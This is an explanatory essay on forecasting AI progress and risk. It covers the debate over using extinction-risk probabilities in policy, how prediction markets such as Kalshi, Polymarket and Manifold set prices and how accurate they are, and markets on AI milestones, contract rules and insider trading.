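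Agreement between forecasters can be misleading for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

The size of a miss can be more informative than the number of misses. The first-year MATH result was far above the range that forecasters considered 90% likely, which suggests that their range was too narrow. The miss is weaker evidence that their next forecast will also be too low, and the forecasters did well on MATH in the second year.

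### Are the forecasts too unreliable to guide policy?

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to such estimates as academic work.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government that limits people's freedom owes the public a justification that reasonable people can accept. Insurers can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI has no similar set of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call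 "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

They also doubt that a good track record can show whose estimate to trust. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, reliably identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

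This overstates the difficulty, because forecasters who answer the same questions are much easier to compare. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and there is only about a 5% chance that none will. So we can detect people who exaggerate small risks. But skill at judging 300 other unlikely events may not carry over to AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion does not depend on this calculation.

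Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts. Her example in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) is Narayanan and Kapoor's own word "negligible", which different readers will understand differently. Numbers also make contradictions easier to find, including an unintended one in one of Hickman's examples. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand after such an attack. Those last two numbers imply a current extinction risk of at least one in 100,000 (1% of one in a thousand), which is ten times the original estimate.

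Hickman also argues that forecasts can be useful without a clear set of past cases. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. In between, Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". This is a good result, but one success is weak evidence, and forecasters can draw on many past invasions but no past human extinction.

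Hickman also suggests putting less trust in people whom AI progress keeps surprising. That makes sense for forecasts of AI's abilities. It has not worked for extinction risk so far, because forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, objected that uncertainty can support either side of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this prediction also has no past cases to support it. They argue in their defence that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom, but that is a principle about government, not evidence that the risk is low. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asks whether policies should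 also work well if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, where a good record is evidence of skill, but they are concerned about how forecasting questions define their terms. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought parity in that sense would mean little for policy.

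Sarma and colleagues take a middle position, advising governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on exact probabilities. Defence planners already do this for a conflict over Taiwan. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) similarly proposes ways for experts to express uncertainty about AI risk without giving a probability. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to spend the most on, and that depends partly on how likely they are.

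Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasts of what would happen under different policies, since a government can't learn from a single probability whether acting would help. These forecasts are harder to score, because a government can only follow one policy at a time. If it acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been wrong or the policy may have worked.

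## How prediction markets work and how accurate they are

Supporters of prediction markets hope to improve forecasts by paying people to correct them. A trader who thinks a market's probability is wrong can bet against it, and the bet moves the probability towards the trader's view.

### From a belief to a price

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and someone is selling it for 45 cents. A trader who believes the event has a 60% chance expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, so buying it brings an expected profit of 15 cents. By their own estimate, the trader still has a 40% chance of losing the 45 cents.

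Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, matches its traders through an order book, a list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell are 100 contracts at 45 cents, 200 at 50 cents and 300 at 58 cents, and the next offer is at 62 cents. Our trader can expect a profit on the first 600 contracts but not on any at 62 cents. If the trader buys all 600, other buyers will have to pay at least 62 cents until someone offers to sell for less.

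People who doubt the event will happen push the price down by selling "yes" contracts or by buying "no" contracts, which pay $1 if it doesn't happen. If one person buys a "yes" contract for 45 cents and another buys a "no" contract for 55 cents, their money adds up to the $1 that the winner receives.

Analysts usually take the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell as the market's probability. This works well when the offers are 44 and 46 cents. Offers of 30 and 60 cents also have a midpoint of 45, but a trader whose estimate is anywhere between 30% and 60% has no reason to accept either one.

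### Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule

An order book works badly for obscure questions, because there may be nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson devised a solution called the logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, a program always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula, and a sponsor covers its losses.

Let *q*ʏ and *q*ɴ be the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that the program has sold. The formula is a cost function:

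*C* = *b* ln(e^(*q*ʏ/*b*) + e^(*q*ɴ/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, which determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. The log-odds of *p*, the price of a "yes" contract in dollars, are (*q*ʏ − *q*ɴ)/*b*, so changing the log-odds by one always takes *b* contracts.

Suppose the sponsor sets *b* at $100 and opens the market at 50 cents, and early sales of about 20 "no" contracts lower the "yes" price to 45 cents. The trader who believes the event has a 60% chance then buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. In log-odds, the price rises from −0.20 to 0.41, which takes about 61 contracts. *C* rises from $79.85 to $111.70, so the trader pays $31.85, or an average of 52.5 cents per contract. The trader gains $28.77 if the event happens and loses the $31.85 if it doesn't.

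The $28.77 is 100 × (ln 0.60 − ln 0.45), which is *b* times the improvement in the market's log score. The program therefore pays traders for making the forecast better and charges them for making it worse. Because the log score is strictly proper, a trader who cares only about expected profit does best by moving the price exactly to their own estimate of the probability.

The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the correct answer from 50% all the way to 100%, which costs the sponsor *b* ln 2, or $69.31. For *n* outcomes that start out equally likely, the maximum loss is *b* ln *n*, so a market with ten outcomes and the same *b* could cost up to $230. A larger *b* lets people trade more before the price moves far, but it raises the sponsor's maximum loss.

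An organisation can use this kind of subsidy to pay for forecasts on subjects that few people want to bet on. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* describes pilot markets in which meteorologists and climate scientists used Hanson's rule to forecast two quantities at once. An order book would have needed buyers and sellers for every combination of the two quantities' values.

### Why a price might be accurate

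The theory behind prediction markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered local knowledge better than any central planner can. According to *Ideometrics*, Hanson proposed in 1990 that scientists trade "idea futures" on the answers to scientific questions. In 2000 he proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other well-known scholars signed a statement arguing that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making".

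One argument for prediction markets is that people who stake more money have more influence, and those who are often wrong lose money. In a poll that gives everyone one vote, an expert counts for no more than someone who is guessing. Research on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market, fits this account. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors traced the market's accuracy to about 3% of traders, with the majority paying for that accuracy through their losses.

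A market's price can differ from its traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. Suppose ten people each stake $30. Seven believe that an event has a 72% chance, and three believe 10%, so the average belief is about 53%. At a price of 70 cents, the seven spend $210 on 300 "yes" contracts, and the three spend $90 on 300 "no" contracts at 30 cents each. Supply matches demand, so the market settles at 70 cents, 17 points above the average belief. The price can also differ from the average belief because some traders stake far more than others, or because a business buys a contract as insurance against an event that it considers unlikely.

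Theory therefore can't show how closely prices match the frequency of events. Several researchers checked this in 2026 using very large sets of past trades.

### A million resolved questions

The broadest study is *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, PNAS, October 2026). It covers about a million resolved questions in twelve fields from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus users state probabilities without trading.

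The forecasts were well calibrated overall. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that they already were after the first quarter of a contract's life. Prices later became more accurate mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the overall result, "Can't beat that," but the average doesn't show errors in particular fields. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections. These opposite errors can partly cancel when researchers pool all the questions.

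The technology result is a poor reason to lower a market's forecast of an AI benchmark score. It seems to conflict with the record on AI benchmarks, where most forecasts have been too low, but NEWSru.co.il gives neither the size of the error nor a separate result for AI. Technology questions can also be about product launches and company deadlines, which often slip, as Tesla's robotaxis did.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is the wrong test. A market that gave every sports team a 50% chance of winning each game would be perfectly calibrated over a season, but as useless as one that gave each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope.

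This problem affects real data. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) examined the prices of 347,373 Kalshi contracts halfway through their lives. It found that 88% were priced between 45 and 50 cents, mostly because Kalshi lists huge numbers of short-term contracts that are close to coin flips. Those prices averaged 47.5%, and the events happened 45.8% of the time, so the prices were well calibrated but not very useful. The rest of Kalshi's contracts were also well calibrated, with an average error of 0.7 percentage points, so the large share of near coin flips wasn't hiding a serious failure in the others.

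Decker prefers to compare the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them, including a conflict forecast from Uppsala University, except the odds in sports betting. Sports betting is a much older kind of prediction market.

### The meaning of a 70-cent price

The same price can imply different probabilities in different fields. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each field and length of time before the contract closed, Le fitted this equation:

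ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *k* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the price and *P* is how often events at that price happened. If *a* is zero and *k* is 1, the prices are perfectly calibrated. If *k* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts on likely events are too cheap and those on unlikely events too expensive. If *k* is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table gives *k* for Kalshi. The last column converts a price of 70 cents using only *k*, so its figures are approximate.

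| Field | Final hour | 1–2 days before | Over a month before | What 70 cents implies over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 69% |

Prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50 cents in every field except entertainment. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at nearly every time horizon, and Polymarket's political prices showed the same pattern. When Le counted outcomes directly instead of using the equation, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, and weather events at the same price about 69%.

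A reader could use such figures to correct a price, but they are less precise than you would expect from 353 million trades. The millions of political trades on Kalshi came from only about 850 separate events, and trades on the same event are not independent. After allowing for this, Le estimates that about half of the variation in *k* is noise.

Le's comparison also provides no correction for AI prices, because technology is not among the six fields and Polymarket's contracts on technology launches fall into a miscellaneous group that Le left out. An AI contract trading at 70 cents a month before it closes could be priced too close to 50 cents, as in most other fields, or too high, as in the technology questions on the four platforms. The two studies don't show which is more likely.

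### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

The heads of Polymarket and Kalshi advertise their markets as sources of truth, and they base that claim largely on the billions of dollars traded there each month. More money should attract better-informed traders and make small pricing errors worth correcting.

Asterisk (2026) published a test of this idea using markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. The author removed sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and other subjects that seemed to have no practical use, leaving 13,500 of about 194,000 markets. Of these, 6,797 seemed potentially useful, such as those that tracked the risk of a war or the future of a tariff. The author then compared trading volume with accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

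Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. This may be because the most popular subjects attract the least informed traders, and experts take time to arrive. Another possible explanation is that some high-volume markets have only a few traders, each betting thousands of dollars.

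The author heads FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and could gain customers if people lose faith in markets. FutureSearch's own tools also sorted the markets into useful and useless ones. But the author built Google's current internal prediction market and has long argued that larger markets would be more accurate, so the result went against that belief.

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University reached similar results in a study of about 2,500 markets. Markets with more trading were not more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for the type of event, according to Good Authority's *the perils of election prediction markets*. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Polymarket was the least accurate of the platforms they compared and Kalshi the second least accurate.

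Clinton and Huang also found that prices for the 2024 US presidential election differed across four platforms. In an efficient market, traders would quickly remove such gaps. If "yes" costs 52 cents on one platform and "no" costs 40 cents on another, a trader can buy both for 92 cents. If the two contracts have the same rules, the pair always pays $1, for a profit of 8 cents before fees. Lasting gaps suggest that too few traders are able or willing to move money between platforms.

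All these comparisons are hard to interpret because people choose which markets to trade in. If exciting questions are also harder, popular markets will look less accurate than they would on equally hard questions. Decker tried to get around this by using Polymarket traders' chance wins. Suppose two people take opposite sides of an evenly priced election contract, and one also bets on New York's weather while the other bets on basketball. The winner tends to put some of the winnings into their other market, so the election result sends extra money to weather or basketball more or less at random. This extra money did not change accuracy in the short run, because it did not change prices.

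Money may still improve accuracy. Decker points out that traders who expect a large market may spend more on research and better models before they trade, which a sudden windfall would not reveal. Very small markets can be badly wrong. In 2021, Kalshi listed weekly questions about COVID-19 that attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One question was whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in a late-December week, and it traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived. The answer was yes, which gives that price a Brier score of 0.94.

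Large trades don't necessarily improve a price either. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that *k* was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts, so the large trades took place at less accurate prices. The evidence for the same pattern on Polymarket was unconvincing. In standard economic models, by contrast, large trades tend to reflect inside information and make prices more accurate.

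### Real money, play money and no money

Hypermind, the company that ran Steinhardt's 2021 benchmark contest, has also run a play-money market since 2014. Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can't buy more, so people who forecast badly lose influence. The best traders share small cash prizes, which have totaled about €72,000 over twelve years.

Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from such markets for 25 years, compared Hypermind's record with Polymarket's and Kalshi's:

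| | Hypermind | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, each platform's own mix of subjects | 0.119 | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix of subjects | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
| Average calibration error, percentage points | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The adjustment removes more than half of Kalshi's apparent disadvantage. Kalshi scored 0.336 on sports questions, which Hypermind rarely asks, and 0.073 on economics, which Hypermind asks often. Even within one subject, the platforms asked different questions over different periods, and the adjusted scores rest on only 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three platforms are probably about equally accurate, and these figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

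Comparing accuracy scores can be very misleading when the questions differ in difficulty. *empirical calibration of polymarket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.025 for Polymarket prices 24 hours before resolution. It cites scores of about 0.07 to 0.10 for Metaculus and 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters in an earlier geopolitical tournament. The superforecasters' scores are six to eight times higher than Polymarket's, but they answered harder questions, and the answers to many questions are almost obvious a day before resolution. The Asterisk article reports that real-money markets shared too few questions with Manifold and Metaculus for a proper comparison.

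A fairer method is to give the same questions to similar groups of people. In an article for Scientific American, researchers describe a two-year tournament in which they randomly assigned people to trade in markets or to state probabilities in "prediction polls". Across about half a million predictions on almost 300 geopolitical questions, the polls' errors were 10–20% smaller than the markets'.

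According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, participants in these polls, unlike respondents to ordinary opinion polls, could update their probabilities as often as they liked, learned quickly how they had done and had incentives to be accurate. An algorithm then combined their answers. The best polls matched or beat the markets only with the best algorithms, so the result doesn't show that a simple average of opinions would do as well.

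Markets did slightly better than surveys at predicting whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. *Predicting replicability* covers 103 such findings. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 75 of them (73%), and the average survey answer was for 68 (66%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

So accurate forecasts do not seem to require real money, although some reward for accuracy probably helps. This matters to governments, because betting on wars and disasters can be politically impossible. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency tried to use prediction markets for geopolitical forecasting, but opposition in Congress quickly ended the project. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, recalls that critics objected to bets on national security and some said they could help terrorists,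 while defenders insisted that the forecasts needed real money.

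## Prediction markets on AI

Most betting on AI is about which company will have the top-ranked model a few weeks from now. Asterisk reports that by early 2026 Polymarket and Kalshi had a few dozen markets on AI, with about $25 million traded on questions of this kind. That is little by the platforms' standards. People traded $238 million on whether President Trump would nominate Judy Shelton to chair the Federal Reserve, and about 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports. Release dates are also popular, and The Information reports that bets on one OpenAI model release reached nearly $10 million in late 2025.

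A typical contract asked whether Google would have the top AI model on 31 August 2025. It attracted 3,554 traders and $2 million, according to Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31?* The winner was the company with the highest score at noon that day on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by users' votes. A tie would have gone to the company whose name came first alphabetically. The contract used scores with Arena's "style control" off, a setting that adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. A similar contract for September used scores with it on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* Because the setting can change the rankings, two such contracts could have different winners on the same day.

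An Asterisk article expresses doubt that these prices would help anyone choose an AI provider, a business partner or a regulation. A company about to sign a two-year contract with an AI supplier needs to know how well the model will do the company's work and at what price. Arena votes measure neither, and some of Kalshi's markets cover only the current week. In late 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11–15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, but an announcement depends on what OpenAI chooses to call AGI as well as on its technology.

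The blogger Scott Alexander lists questions that matter more, including whether the AI bubble will pop and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He points out in *Mantic Monday* (Alexander, 2026) that many such questions take years to resolve, depend on what else happens, or have no clear test.

### Prices compared with surveys

Nobody appears to have systematically compared AI market prices with surveys and panels on the same questions and dates. The nearest equivalents are studies of Metaculus, which is not a market. For example, Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111 in an AI tournament, that had resolved by June 2023. A few individual questions do allow a rough comparison with markets.

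The question with the longest record is whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The early figures come from Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) and the comments below it.

| Date | Source | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Christiano | 8% |
| February 2022 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% |
| Early 2022 | Manifold | 58%, then 40% |
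| October 2022 | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% |
| October 2022 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 8.6% |
| About February 2025 | Manifold | 82% |
| About April 2025 | Kalshi | 30% |
| July 2025, just before the results | Manifold | About 40% |

Manifold's traders did much better than the tournament's forecasters in 2022. Their 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters. But a single trader had moved the price from 58% to 40%, so neither price reflected a settled consensus. Like the AI Digest volunteers, the first people to bet on such a question may have been unusually optimistic about AI.

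Commenters on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* recall that the price moved in the wrong direction in 2025, falling from about 85% to about 40%. They also quote a researcher who gave AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, a 70% chance of gold. That forecast was closer to the outcome but picked the wrong kind of system, because general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard instead. Manifold's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

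Kalshi's much lower price probably reflected its rules more than its traders' views on AI. Its contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, needed confirmation from two outside bodies, including the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge. That challenge required developers to publish the AI's code before the contest began. Yudkowsky had called this requirement "the sort of foolish little real-world obstacle" that can make a correct prediction count as false.

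People traded about $1 million on Polymarket, which had similar rules. The last trades listed in Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* were at 0.1 cents for "yes", even though two companies' systems had scored at gold level. Anyone who took that price as the chance that AI could win gold would have been badly misled.

Before Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported OpenAI's solution in September 2026, markets and surveys had given these chances of AI solving such a problem before 2030:

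| Source | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|
| Manifold, asking for the year | 55% |
| Manifold, yes-or-no question | 31% |
| Metaculus | 26% |
| LEAP experts | About 23% |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | About 11% |

The last two figures assume that a solution was equally likely in each year that the problems remained open. The markets did somewhat better than the surveys, but the gap between Manifold's two questions is larger than the gap between its yes-or-no question and the AI Impacts survey. The yes-or-no question, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, had 173 traders, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had only 46. Thin trading probably caused much of the difference, though the two prices may also come from different dates.

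In January 2026, Polymarket opened a market on the best FrontierMath score an OpenAI GPT model would reach by 30 June. Around mid-May, traders gave a 66% chance to a score of at least 60% and a 25% chance to at least 70%, according to Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* (2026). These odds imply a median of about 64%. LEAP's experts had expected 75% by 2030, but they answered nearly a year earlier, without the recent evidence traders had. Total trading in the market was less than $35,000. By September, the record for any model was 94%.

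Prices on model releases can change quickly when news leaks. Miller (2026) reports in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* that the price of a contract on OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% within a week after a leak from the company's coding tool. Surveys can't react that fast, though few people outside the industry need to know a release date a few days early.

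### Paying for more useful markets

Sponsors could pay for markets on questions that matter more. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay in the newsletter Empiricrafting, proposes contracts on employment and wages in individual occupations one, two and five years ahead. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these figures every year for about 830 occupations. A contract might pay out if the reported number of bookkeepers in a given year falls below a stated level. Students could use the prices to choose a career, and governments could use them to design retraining programmes, which can take years to produce results.

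These contracts would not separate AI's effect from other causes. The essay rejects questions that try to, such as whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. It also recommends contracts on what AI can do, such as its score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark or whether it can pass Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar house. If traders expected AI to improve fast but employment to change slowly, the two sets of prices would show that they expected slow adoption.

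The essay proposes that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors should pay. A sponsor could trade on both sides of a contract, at the risk of losing money, or it could reward other people for posting offers that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices. Polymarket already allows the second approach.

The cost of doing this is unknown, but Hanson's market scoring rule allows a rough estimate. Employment contracts for 830 occupations at three dates would make 2,490 markets. With *b* set at $10,000, the sponsor could lose up to $6,931 on each, or about $17 million in total. A trader who correctly moved a price from 50% to 60% would expect to earn only about $200, which doesn't pay for much research. A sponsor with $17 million would probably learn more by subsidizing a few dozen markets more heavily.

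A Metaculus employee replied to the essay that Metaculus already runs a tournament on how AI will affect jobs, with a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid forecasters. Such a tournament is far cheaper, and the evidence on play-money markets and prediction polls suggests it can be just as accurate. Another commenter warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies high confidence without adding new information.

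A more basic objection is that people may not use the forecasts. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with little effect on institutions, according to a former employee writing in Asterisk. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues that forecasting projects have received many millions of dollars that could have gone to other causes. Sempere blames the choice of questions. One AI tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030, which hardly anyone needs to know to make a decision. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, or how a funder will later judge its own grants. Before paying for a market, a sponsor could likewise find someone who would act on its price.

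### Contracts that take years to pay

Even a well-funded market can give a poor forecast if its contracts tie up money for a long time. Suppose a trader believes that an event ten years away has a 60% chance of happening, the platform pays no interest on stakes, and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 1/1.04¹⁰, or about 68 cents, today. A "yes" contract that pays a dollar is therefore worth 60% of that to the trader, about 41 cents, and a "no" contract 40%, about 27 cents. The trader will buy "yes" only below 41 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than about 73 cents, and has no reason to trade at any price in between.

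For a trader who assigns a probability *p*, with a yearly return *r* and *T* years to wait, this range runs from *p*/(1 + *r*)^*T* to 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. Its width is 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*, which does not depend on *p*.

| Years until the contract pays | Prices at which the trader does nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58 to 62 cents |
| 2 | 55 to 63 cents |
| 5 | 49 to 67 cents |
| 10 | 41 to 73 cents |

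The effect is worst for very unlikely events. Someone certain that an event won't happen within ten years would pay no more than 68 cents for a "no" contract, so "yes" could stay at 30 cents without anyone betting against it. A 30% price for AGI by some distant date might therefore reflect a 30% chance or very little chance.

Traders notice this cost. The person who bet Manifold's Olympiad market down to 40% in 2022 thought the price was a bargain but complained that the money would be locked up for years. Planning to sell early reduces the problem, but only for traders who expect other people to change their minds soon.

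The direct solution is to pay interest. Kalshi began paying it on customers' cash and open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward for holding contracts in selected long-dated markets in 2025. If the platform in the example paid the full 4%, the range would disappear, and if it paid 3%, the range would shrink to between 53 and 65 cents. Manifold instead lends traders back some of their play money to bet elsewhere while they wait.

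### When the payout is worthless

Paying interest does not help with a contract on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Even a trader who thought extinction likely would have no financial reason to buy the contract, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe.

Sempere points out a similar problem with good outcomes. If AI makes everyone enormously rich, winning a bet that it would do so will hardly matter. Suppose a trader gives such a boom a 50% chance and expects an extra dollar to be worth only a tenth as much to them afterwards. Ignoring interest, the most they should pay for a "yes" contract is about 9 cents.

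Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty when they looked for more bets. Christiano offered one on whether the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. Yudkowsky would have won if the world ended before four such years had passed, and Christiano admitted that it was "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out only just before the end.

Two people can avoid this by having the sceptic pay first. If the world survives to an agreed date, the worried person repays a larger sum. Ignoring interest, someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe should be willing to repay up to $111 for every $100 received. However, the sceptic has to trust the other person to repay years later, and someone who just needs cash might accept the same terms. The other option is to bet on earlier events related to the risk, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament who disagreed about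 extinction made similar short-range forecasts.

### Disputed results

Someone also has to decide which bets won. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the rules, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority. The designers expect this to favour the true answer, because it is the easiest one for strangers to agree on.

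Voting doesn't always settle a market correctly. In March 2025, traders who had bet on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States pushed through a "yes" vote while Polymarket's staff were away, although the apparent agreement had collapsed. A Polymarket employee recommended "no" two minutes before voting closed, then switched to "yes" because it was too late to change the result. Alexander considers this the only real failure among the recent disputes he describes. The others arose from ambiguous rules. In one, people had bet more than $100 million on a market that depended on whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president was a suit.

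He also notes that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi about five thousand, so a few bad cases are a small share. AI questions may be more prone to such cases than most, because companies choose their products' names and the tests they publish. The rules for one set of contracts on GPT-5's release date, listed in Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 6?*, accepted any product "recognized as a successor to GPT-4" but excluded anything called GPT-4.5. Even precise rules can go wrong if they name a judge with stricter conditions than traders expect, as happened with the Olympiad contracts.

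Manifold avoided that in its own Olympiad market by letting either Christiano or Yudkowsky confirm the result. Traders then argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems, until Christiano told them he would count only the 2025 contest (Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*). A human judge can clear up such points as they arise, but traders then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the event.

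### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI companies often know the answers to these questions before anyone else, and some seem to have bet on them. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not reveal what the employee had bet on. The same report describes 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made over $13,000 between them in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. The timing of these accounts' bets is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders were insiders.

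The largest case involving an AI company began in May 2026, when US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering. They allege that Spagnuolo used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made a profit of about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on search trends rather than AI models, according to Fortune (2026).

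Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate forecasts. Prediction markets have made a similar case, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information. Insiders could add a great deal to forecasts of AI. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that people at leading laboratories usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else. But even insiders can be surprised, as many OpenAI researchers were by the company's Olympiad result.

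However, insiders can drive other traders away. Suppose a dealer in a 50-cent contract knows that one trade in ten comes from someone who already knows the outcome. To break even, the dealer has to sell "yes" at 55 cents and buy it at 45, which makes trading expensive for everyone else. The known bets on AI releases came only days before the announcements, so they could not have improved forecasts for long.

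Some insiders can change the result they are betting on. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Shortly before the contract resolved, the maps briefly showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The institute called the edit unauthorised and dismissed a staff member. An employee who could delay an AI model's release by a day, or choose which test score to publish, could influence a contract in a similar way.

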